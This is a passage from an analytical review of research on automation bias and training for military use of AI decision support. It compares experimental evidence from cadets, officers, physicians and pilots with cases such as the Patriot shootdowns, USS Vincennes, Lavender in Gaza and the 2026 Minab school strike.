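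The missing comparison matters even more for the final answers. Cadets may have moved back towards saving civilians because the second recommendation persuaded them. Or the influence of the first may have worn off within minutes, and they would have moved back anyway. A short pause before approving a strike might be a useful safeguard if influence wears off that quickly, but would achieve little if it takes a contrary recommendation to undo the first one. The researchers could have separated these explanations by asking some cadets for a third answer without giving them a second recommendation. Reversing the order of the recommendations for others would have shown whether the influence of the advice to save civilians also wears off.

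### Why the dilemma does not test IHL

The study involves military users and advice from a machine, but no legal rule. The dilemma has no military objective and no stated military advantage, so a cadet cannot assess proportionality. The cadet has to choose whose lives to give up, with the deaths of soldiers and civilians combined in one total.

IHL does not judge an attack by the total number of deaths. A commander may not direct an attack at civilians to reduce that number, however large the reduction. The dilemma also leaves out precautions, so a cadet could not look for a smaller weapon, a later hour or another way to end the fighting. Because the law does not determine which of the five options is correct, a cadet's first answer cannot be scored as right or wrong, and the harmful and helpful switch rates do not apply.

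Some cadets answered in nearly legal terms anyway. One wrote that "noncombatant rights are protected", and others reasoned that soldiers had signed up to fight and civilians had not. Both answers are good signs in a future officer, but the second is a moral argument about who should bear the risks of war, and a cadet could accept it without knowing what Article 57 requires.

The cadets' written explanations also give some evidence on whether machines encourage people to think in numbers. Tossell and colleagues say that cadets with the robot were more inclined to justify their answers with calculations. After the first recommendation, 20 of 41 cadets in the robot group (49 per cent) referred to reducing total deaths or achieving the mission, compared with 9 of 21 in the human group (43 per cent), a difference small enough to be chance. After the second recommendation, the robot group did so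 less often than the human group (22 per cent compared with 38 per cent).

On this evidence, advice from a machine does not narrow people's reasoning more than the same advice from a human. Any narrowing may come from the advice itself or from the figure in it. In the earlier experiment on proportionality, reading that an attack would kill 30 civilians affected academics' own limits, although no machine was involved. Dorsey could therefore be right that numbers displace judgement, but wrong if she expected the effect to depend on AI.

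### What senior officers say they trust

Surveys of trust measure people's opinions of a system and don't show whether they follow it. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55, and the American military will choose its future generals and admirals from this group. They resemble the commanders who approve the use of force much more closely than 19-year-old cadets do.

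Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents rate invented cases whose features vary randomly and independently, so the researcher can estimate how much each feature contributes to the rating. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI technology in a large war and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. The descriptions varied in nine features, including the technology's purpose, its precision, the degree of human control, the number of civilian deaths, its contribution to the mission, and who regulated it.

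Precision had one of the clearest effects on trust. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise, or about 3.8 and 3.4 on the original five-point scale. Officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence (0.68) and protection (0.66) than for strikes. They also trusted it more when humans kept some control and when it was subject to international regulation.

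The officers' preferences were sensible and fairly consistent. When Lushenko repeated one scenario before and after the main task, the answers agreed 87 per cent of the time. He concludes that the results contradict scholars who claim that service members defer to machines uncritically. But the officers never received a recommendation to follow or reject, so the survey can't show whether they would defer to one. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology in the expectation that it will perform reliably, whereas his respondents only rated descriptions. An officer could rate strike software 2 out of 5 in a classroom and still approve its target in an operation because there was no time to find another source.

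The descriptions given to officers also included the outcome of each use of the technology. Someone who reads that a system caused many civilian deaths can easily say that they distrust it. An operator has to decide before the outcome is known, often with only a confidence figure and a supplier's assurances. The survey is therefore probably better evidence of which systems officers would want to buy than of how they would use them.

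Trust in one task may also be a poor guide to trust in another. Lushenko argues that the attitudes he measured probably carry over from strategic decisions to the battlefield, but he also cites a 2024 survey of cadets, which he conducted with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, as showing that service members distinguish between the two. Research on drones provides similar evidence. Brookings' *Trust but verify*, an earlier summary of Lushenko's results, cites a 2017 finding by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald that soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when ground forces were under fire. Drone operators disputed those findings, perhaps because they knew the technology better or had more reason to defend it.

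The cadets' comments in Tossell's study show why researchers have to measure trust and behaviour separately. One cadet with a robot adviser wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and several others had similar doubts. Nobody with a human adviser questioned whether the adviser could reason morally. Yet the robot group was no less responsive overall, as 49 per cent changed their answer after the first recommendation, compared with 48 per cent of those with a human adviser. The sceptics may have been among those who kept their original answer, so these figures do not prove that any cadet followed advice they claimed to distrust.

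### Deference to machines or to any adviser

The evidence so far suggests that people defer mostly because they are given advice, whether it comes from a human or a machine. The cadets in Tossell's study changed their answers about equally often whether a robot or a human advised them, and the West Point cadets in the aircraft experiment showed no clear difference either. In the Israeli experiments, people trusted the machine less than the human. None of these three studies found that military participants deferred more to AI than to humans.

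Equal deference is the less certain part of this conclusion. With only 21 cadets in Tossell's human group, the study could have missed a real gap of 20 percentage points. Both kinds of adviser also gave recommendations in writing, which may have hidden differences that would appear in conversation.

The results may differ because the source matters most when people can't check what it tells them. An officer who reads that a building contains a weapons store has to decide whether to believe the source, and may well believe a fellow officer sooner than a program. Once the officer has more of the underlying information, the source matters less, which fits the Israeli result. The West Point cadets could look at the aircraft, and Tossell's cadets could compare the options themselves, so neither group depended on the adviser for the facts. No experiment has yet varied both the source and the opportunity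 to check it.

If people defer to any confident adviser, human or AI, an army that tests operators only with AI advice may mistake that deference for automation bias. To find out, it would have to give some participants the same wrong advice under a human analyst's name. The result would also affect what the army teaches. Officers taught only to distrust software might carefully check an AI system's label for a warehouse, but accept the same mistake from a colleague who had copied it into a briefing.

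## Whether training reduces deference: trials from other professions

None of the military experiments, including the West Point comparison, assigned training at random, so they can't show whether it teaches officers to resist wrong advice. In medicine, aviation and laboratory simulations, researchers have changed the training or the procedure and measured the result. The participants were doctors, pilots, students and members of the public, all working with automated advice, though in the older studies it came from much simpler software than today's AI. None of these studies tested military users or a legal rule.

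### Teaching doctors about AI

A course in AI literacy is the nearest civilian equivalent to the training that the Political Declaration asks of states. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify*, set out the protocol for a randomised trial with physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. The 44 participants had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. Half saw the original recommendations, and the other half saw versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

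The resulting preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports an average score of 84.9 per cent for physicians given unaltered advice and 73.3 per cent for those given the faulty set. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. These scores cover all six cases, so if the errors did not affect the three cases with sound advice, physicians scored about 28 points lower on the three with faulty advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT.

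Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Untrained physicians might have lost 40 points, or the same 28. But the doctors still had a serious weakness after 20 hours of teaching, part of it on this problem, and most armies will probably spend less time on such training.

In 2026 the same team tried giving physicians better information as they made their decisions. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, who again worked on six cases with errors planted in three. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and, beside each recommendation, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average of assessments by three language models from different families. The second group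 scored 7.6 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This result supports adding a second source more than it supports training. The light showed doctors which answers to doubt, and no course can do that in advance. A targeting cell could copy the idea by running several classifiers on the same video. But if they had all learned from the same images, they might all mistake the bakery truck for a military one, and the green light would wrongly indicate that the answer could be trusted.

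Skill at the task itself gives some protection against deference. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent, so even they got most cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

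Expertise may not make users less susceptible to a system's recommendations. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people who knew the task better were better at telling the cases apart, but seeing a recommendation made them more inclined to answer "yes", just as it did with novices. This suggests that an analyst who is good at telling military trucks from civilian ones could still call more of them military once the software starts making recommendations.

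### Letting trainees see the system fail

Telling trainees that a system makes mistakes may have little effect if they then watch it work correctly for hours. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey of the Berlin Institute of Technology therefore tested what happens when trainees experience actual failures during practice. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), they had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system, and analysed the results of 23. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The students could check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but had to click to see each one.

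All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During practice, half of them also encountered two faults that the aid did not report, and the experimenter told them afterwards how well they had detected the faults. In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one. It later missed another and then misdiagnosed the last one.

| Event in the test | Warned only | Warned, and met unreported faults in practice |
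|---|---|---|
| Failed to notice the first unreported fault | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second unreported fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The groups were tiny, so 80 per cent means about eight students. But the difference at the first unreported fault is hard to attribute to chance, and the warning alone did very little. In the second row, the students who had only heard the warning did almost as well as the others, but by then they had experienced a failure.

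The benefit did not extend to the wrong diagnosis. Students who had learned that the alarm could fail to sound watched the system more closely during quiet periods, but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the other students. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, trainees who had met wrong diagnoses checked later ones more carefully but did not watch more closely when the aid reported nothing.

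In the warehouse example, the unreported fault corresponds to the bus with no box around it, and the wrong diagnosis corresponds to the bakery truck with a military label. An exercise that teaches analysts to look for unmarked buses would probably leave them just as willing to believe the label on the truck, so the course has to include both kinds of error.

The best evidence that more careful checking reduces errors comes from a larger experiment on the same simulation. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), trained 88 engineering students, who all first had to pass a test of diagnosing faults by hand. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of those 44 followed it (4.5 per cent), compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail (20.4 per cent).

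Trust fell sharply after the early failure and recovered slowly over the next hour or so, but never reached the level of the group that had seen no failure. An instructor would want roughly this result. However, the longest gap between the two failures was about two hours, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would last until a deployment three months later.

Reichenbach and colleagues also looked at why 11 students followed the wrong advice. Six had not checked everything they needed to. The other five had looked at every relevant reading, but four of them seemed to have little or no awareness of what they had seen. An army that counts clicks to prove that its analysts verify targets would have recorded those four as having checked properly.

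*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it occurs in novices, experts and teams. The conclusion about training fits the Berlin results if "prevent" means "eliminate". Even if some bias remained, a fall from 20 to 4.5 per cent would matter a great deal to the people in the bakery.

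### Making people answer for their decisions

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants made fewer automation-bias errors when they expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. This suggested that accountability was a cheap remedy any organisation could apply.

Professional pilots had not responded so well. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline-type "glass-cockpit" pilots, who fly with computerised displays, on flights where relying on the automation could lead to omission and commission errors. Telling some pilots that they would be accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation did make fewer errors, but this finding came from comparing pilots afterwards, and conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more.

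Targeting officers are much more like pilots, who have spent years answering for their mistakes, than like students in a laboratory, who have little at stake until the researcher gives them a stake. Reminding commanders of a legal responsibility they already have will probably add little, although there is not much evidence either way. In a thesis on accountability, Wilkins notes that little research has examined it in people's work with automation.

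Newer evidence concerns financial stakes instead of responsibility. In the third experiment of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), AI advice reduced the rate at which people declined to answer by about 30 percentage points, and raising the stakes made no significant difference to this. Stakes did help accuracy a little, as AI advice lowered it by about 17 points without stakes and about 11 with them. The effect on declining to answer matters for the law because an operator who can't say "I don't know" will not apply the rule on doubt about civilian status.

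Deference also depends on which mistakes people expect to answer for. If an officer would face an inquiry for overruling a correct warning, but would be one of many who had accepted a wrong one, accountability would make that officer more likely to defer to the system.

### Answering before the output appears

Another approach changes the order of events rather than people's attitudes. Cognitive forcing functions are procedures that interrupt a quick reaction and make people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and the "diagnostic time-out". With an AI system, the obvious version is to require users to give their own answer before they see the system's output.

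Buçinca and colleagues, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), tested three such procedures online with 199 American adults. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements, and it identified the right ingredient three times in four. Some participants saw its suggestion at once. Others had to answer first, click to request the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds. The table gives the share of ingredients that participants identified correctly. The last row is estimated from the other two.

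| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (estimate) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

The three procedures that forced people to think raised their success rate more than threefold when the AI was wrong, and reduced the share who followed its wrong suggestion from 64 to 48 per cent. But people without AI did far better on those questions than people using it, with or without the procedures. The procedures also seem to have lowered scores by about five points when the AI was right, which is why the overall scores hardly differ. The three procedures did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that answering first is better than a 30-second wait.

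The order also matters when people judge other people rather than meals. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports an experiment in which 150 people in Spain decided whether defendants were guilty, with wrong assessments from a supposed AI system. The wrong assessments misled participants more when they saw them before making their own judgement.

Answering first probably makes people more attached to their answer, but it doesn't necessarily make them better at judging when to give it up. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) re-analysed an earlier experiment and found that deciding first can improve how people rely on AI overall without necessarily helping them tell when the AI is better than they are. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a study with only 27 participants, people who were more confident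 in their first answer were less likely to adopt the AI's, even after the analysis allowed for which of the two was right. If the pattern holds, answering first will lower both the harmful and the helpful switch rates.

A trial with doctors shows that answering before seeing an AI's advice can lead to worse decisions. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), gave 70 American clinicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 designed to compare its reasoning with theirs. Final scores averaged 82 per cent for clinicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis and 85 per cent for those who saw it first, a difference that could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which decide what happens to the patient, those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI on its own scored about as well as either group,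 and the researchers planted no errors in its advice, so clinicians had little to gain from sticking to their own answers. In a trial with planted errors, those who answered first might have done better.

Clinicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case, and Everett and colleagues also found that its supposedly independent analysis then tended to agree with them. In a sample of cases, all three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's output 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. A commander who typed "probable ammunition store" into such a system might get the same phrase back and take it for confirmation. Operators therefore have to record their first answer where the software can't read it.

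### Why accurate systems are harder to train for

Bahner and colleagues cite several experiments in which people became complacent particularly when a system was highly and consistently reliable. In a systematic review, *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017), David Lyell and Enrico Coiera likewise report that consistently accurate systems produce more automation-bias errors. This means that people are more likely to follow the mistakes such a system does make, even though it makes fewer of them.

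Checking takes effort and seldom finds a mistake. If a check takes five minutes and the system is wrong one time in five, an analyst finds a mistake for every 25 minutes of checking. If the system is wrong one time in fifty, each mistake takes more than four hours to find, with other tasks waiting. Each skipped check has no visible consequence, which makes the next one easier to skip. Reichenbach and colleagues describe this as a self-reinforcing loop.

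The more accurate system may still be safer. Suppose operators catch half the errors of a system that is wrong 20 times in 100, but only a tenth of the errors of one that is wrong 2 times in 100. Ten errors get past the first group and fewer than two get past the second. But the army has lost the human check, because the second group misses nearly all of the system's errors. If an enemy then finds a way to cause more errors, the operators will be out of practice at noticing them.

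In Reichenbach's experiment, students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses in a row followed the final wrong one no more often than those who had seen five, which is a reason not to overstate the effect of earlier correct advice. The effect may take longer than an afternoon to develop, or be stronger when people monitor for silent failures than when they judge a diagnosis.

Because errors are rare, instructors must choose between a realistic error rate and giving trainees enough errors to practise on. A trainee who reviews 100 outputs a day from a system that is 98 per cent accurate will see about two errors a day, and needs about ten working days to see 20. Planting errors in a quarter of the outputs is faster, but trainees soon realise that the system is unreliable and become more suspicious than they will be at work. Both trials with Pakistani physicians had this problem, because half the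 advice was wrong for every physician who received any faulty advice.

Airport security partly solves this problem with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, at a low rate and without warning, and tells screeners the image was fake after they respond. A military unit could do the same with recorded missions, a few at a time over many months, but inserting false targets into a live operation would be unsafe.

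### Losing the skill to disagree

Training before deployment assumes that operators will keep the skill they arrive with. Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation reduces operators' chance to practise, yet they need more skill than average when they have to take over from an automatic process, because something has usually gone wrong.

The most direct recent evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In procedures without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it and 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign AI to doctors, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. Even so,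 a fall of six percentage points within a few months is large for doctors who had done the procedure thousands of times.

Much of the wider alarm rests on weaker evidence. According to *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, warnings that AI may encourage trainees to accept its answers too early come from papers based on opinions and surveys. The Berlin simulation in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared aids that did more or less of the work. Students had trouble returning to manual work only after using the most automated aid. An army might therefore preserve some skill by leaving operators part of the analysis to do.

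Airline pilots who rely on automation lose some skills sooner than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gradually took away the automation. The pilots could still handle the aircraft fairly well, even those who seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that the computers normally did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. A targeting officer might similarly remember the test for a military objective for years while losing the ability to assess a warehouse from raw video and intercepts.

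People can also learn the system's mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away, and extended them to ambiguous cases on which it had never advised them. They had acquired a wrong rule, which is different from losing a skill in the usual sense. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a warning reduced this effect in a similar task, classifying tissue samples, so a plain warning seems worth giving, at least for this problem.

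Inherited errors could distort the harmful switch rate, on which much of the evidence depends. An analyst who has spent a year with software that labels bakery trucks as military may now make the same mistake before seeing the output. The analyst's unaided judgement would then match the output, and the harmful switch rate would be zero.

### What carries over to targeting

The students in the Berlin simulation knew at once when they had followed a wrong diagnosis, because the alarm stayed red after the repair, but a commander who approves a strike on a bakery may never find out. The records may list the bakery as a destroyed ammunition store, and everyone involved will then trust the system slightly more. Experience on operations could therefore even make operators worse. Operators can learn only from errors they discover, so most of the learning has to happen in exercises built from cases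 whose facts have since been established.

Deception is a harder problem than the faults in the simulated spacecraft, because an enemy can choose when to deceive and, knowing what the software looks for, can park missile launchers under hospital awnings and put decoys in barracks. Failure training also improved people's ability to catch only the kind of failure they had met, so teaching operators known tricks may prepare them mainly for those tricks. It would be better to give a separate team a free hand to invent new ones for every exercise, although no trial has tested whether variety makes people more alert to deception in general. In the physician trials, which come closest to deception, researchers deliberately mixed clinically significant errors with good advice, and trained doctors did badly.

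Conditions in a headquarters are probably also worse than those the physicians faced, with over 12 minutes per case. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* finds complacency mainly when other tasks compete for attention, and finds that simple practice does not overcome it. A targeting officer must also attend to radios, chat windows and a queue of further targets. A course that trains one task at a time in a quiet room would therefore look more effective than it is.

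For questions of identity, practice with realistic failures and prompt feedback is still the most promising of these methods, and armed forces can try it without waiting for better evidence. Requiring operators to give their own answer first takes little effort and gives the force a record of what they thought, but with a very good system it could also lead them to reject correct warnings that civilians are present. A course on AI without practice has the least evidence behind it, even though it is the easiest way to comply with most current policies.

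This kind of training suits proportionality less well, because the instructor has no right answer to reveal about whether 50 deaths were excessive. But the instructor can deliberately give the trainee an estimate that leaves out a clinic, then point out the omission immediately afterwards.

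## What systems in use have shown

Experiments leave out much of what operators face in war, such as fatigue, broken radios and an enemy who may really be attacking. Armed forces have used automated systems in those conditions for decades, and some failures left detailed records. The cases below involve two air-defence systems, Patriot and Aegis, which ran on rules that programmers wrote, and Israeli and American targeting systems, which use machine learning. The Patriot case concerns friendly aircraft, so it is about identification rather than a rule of IHL. The forces involved have published full official findings only on the two oldest cases.

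### Patriot in 2003

On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both men aboard. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because it was descending towards the battery much as such a missile would. The Tornado also did not respond to the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment had broken down. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence.

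The British board of inquiry found several causes. The system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons worldwide, though the crew needed to recognise only those Iraq might fire. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. The board considered the crew fully trained, but their training had concentrated on generic threats and covered little about false alarms. It had also taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the system to reclassify it.

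Ten days later, a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), crews had kept their launchers on standby since the Tornado incident to prevent another one. When a false missile track appeared, the commander ordered the launchers to be made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready. If Scharre is right, nobody on the crew decided to fire, and better judgement about the track would have helped only if someone had also remembered that the system was in automatic mode.

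The Pentagon's Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's performance and also concluded that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Automatic operation suited the heavy missile attacks its designers planned for, but in this war the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. An aircraft near a battery was therefore almost certain to be friendly, and crews could have used that to question the label on the screen.

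*Patriot Wars* (2017), by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the Army's study of human factors in these failures, gives the fullest account of the crews' training. Hawley counts eleven engagements by American Patriot units, two of them against friendly aircraft. In his view, crews had practised fixed drills until they could run them quickly, but had little practice in judging whether the system had identified a track correctly. He argues that supervising automation takes more expertise than the Army assumed, and that the Army had still not fully learned this years later.

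Hawley had unusually good access, and the board of inquiry independently reached a similar view of the training. But neither could test whether a better-trained crew would have held fire. Even a better-trained crew might have fired if it had a minute to decide, no reply from the aircraft and no link to headquarters, and feared that it would be killed if it waited.

### USS Vincennes in 1988

Fifteen years earlier, an American crew had made nearly the opposite error. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard the aircraft. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed the plane climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members reported a fighter descending towards them, and the captain had less than four minutes between the first report of a fighter and his decision to fire.

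The Navy's investigators could compare what the crew remembered with the data Aegis had recorded, which makes this record much better than most. They found that the system had worked as designed, and that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led people to distort the data without realising it. O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that later investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

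The crew misread correct data more than they rejected it, so it is a little too simple to say that they overrode the system, and the case fits algorithm aversion only loosely. Aegis did not identify the aircraft as civilian, and its large displays didn't show altitude. Someone had to read the altitude from a smaller screen and compare successive numbers to see that the aircraft was climbing.

The two cases still show the risk of teaching people only to be suspicious of automation. Such a course would have helped the Patriot crew, who would have saved the Tornado by doubting their system, but it might have made the *Vincennes* crew perform worse, because they needed to believe their system to save the airliner.

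### Two services, similar machines

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. Both systems can detect, track and engage targets automatically. According to the report, the Army leaned towards automatic operation and trained crews to trust it, while the Navy kept people more firmly in charge and trained them to know when to use each level of automation. CSET concludes that an organisation's training, doctrine and culture can encourage or limit automation bias, even when the technology is similar.

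This is plausible, and it moves some of the responsibility from the operator to the people who design the job. But two services are a very small sample, and their jobs differ. A Patriot battery mainly defends against ballistic missiles, which leave little time to think, while a ship's crew often watches an aircraft for several minutes. The comparison is also partly between a Navy that had already learned from killing 290 civilians and an Army that had not yet had its own disaster. The habits CSET praises did not prevent every error. In December 2024, a month after the report came out, the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, though both aviators ejected and survived.

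### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The record on Israel's systems is much weaker, because it consists mostly of anonymous testimony and official denials. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* in April 2024 that Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one point marked as many as 37,000 of them.

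Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. One said that in the early weeks of the war he spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike and felt like a mere "stamp of approval". The main check was that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no female fighters and a woman on the list had to be a mistake. This check would miss any man the system had wrongly marked, such as a teacher or civil defence worker.

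Abraham also reports that the military began relying on Lavender's lists after people checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent of them correct. If that rate held for all 37,000, some 3,700 people on the list did not belong to an armed group as the system defined it. Checking a sample is a reasonable way to estimate a system's accuracy, but the law requires a decision about each man, and an officer cannot tell from the sample whether the man on the screen is one of the 3,700.

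The Israeli military rejects this account. It said in 2024 that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the legal definitions. In a 2026 description of Israeli practice, legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers revise proposed targets together in a "target room" before a commander decides, which would make 20-second approvals impossible if every target went through this process.

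The two versions may describe different things. The military has stated what its rules require, while Abraham's sources described what they did during a few frantic weeks. The 20-second checks also applied to suspected junior fighters, and strikes on large buildings or senior commanders may well have received the fuller review. *The New York Times* supported part of Abraham's account in December 2024, when it reported that an order issued on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. That report doesn't establish how long anyone spent checking a name. The system's logs might record this, but the military has not published them.

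In an earlier statement about Gospel, the Israeli military said it aimed for a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the identification made by a person. Agreement is good evidence only if the person made the identification without seeing the recommendation first, because a unit that saw the recommendations could achieve a complete match by approving all of them.

Little is known about how Lavender's users were trained. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) reviewed the reporting on Israel, Ukraine and the United States. They warn that it is hard to identify what part a decision support system played in a particular use of force without privileged access.

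### Maven and the school at Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. O'Connor puts the total after a month at 13,000. American planners used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, intercepts and other sources into one picture. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven also identified which unit was best placed to strike a target and generated attack plans. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

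Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, also quotes Michael Kurilla, the retired general and former head of US Central Command, as saying that the command had built a system able to strike over a thousand targets every 24 hours. A person who approves a target after a few seconds has still made the decision, so Hegseth's answer doesn't address how well people decided.

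On that first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern town of Minab. Reported death tolls range from just over 150 people to Iranian state media's count of 168 children and 14 adults. The most detailed account is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on unnamed officials, some directly involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry.

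The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and the main intelligence database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated the school from the base by 2017 and that it had a football pitch by 2018. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the database. Staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and Maven listed it among the recommended targets for the first day.

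Targeting officials apparently had little other information. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a *New York Times* report that the officials' satellite imagery was seven years old and did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, since a picture from 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch. Perhaps the imagery was older than reported, or perhaps nobody recognised the building in it as a school. Either way, an operator who noticed the date would have had a reason to ask for a newer picture.

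### Did AI play a part?

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published three weeks after the strike, Albergotti (2026) reported that the fault lay with the analysts who had built the target list over many years. His sources, former officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, described a fixed target that lawyers could examine long in advance and that human reviewers would normally recheck 24 to 48 hours before an attack. He added that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because even an internet search could have revealed the school.

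In the later account, the original mistake was also human, but officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent information. The officials could not explain why personnel expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

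If the officials are right, Minab involved an omission error like the students' in the spacecraft simulation. Here, though, the users assumed the software was doing a check it wasn't built to do, so they stopped doing the check themselves and took the lack of a warning as reassurance. The software could have contributed to the deaths even while working exactly as its maker intended.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that nothing reported so far establishes that an AI system independently decided to attack a school. It is also unclear whether Maven changed the outcome, since a first-day target list compiled by hand might have included the site with the same wrong label. Image recognition, the part of Maven with published error rates, seems to have had little to do with the strike. Older Pentagon figures repeated by Air Force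 Times put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60 per cent, against 84 per cent for human analysts, but the error at Minab was in a database entry.

In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission concluded, in a finding that is not legally binding, that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack, which is a war crime. Legal training could have mattered most in applying the duty to verify, by leading a commander to ask how anyone knew that the site was still a base. A commander who accepted the label would have had no difficulty applying the definition of a military objective, since a Revolutionary Guard base plainly meets it.

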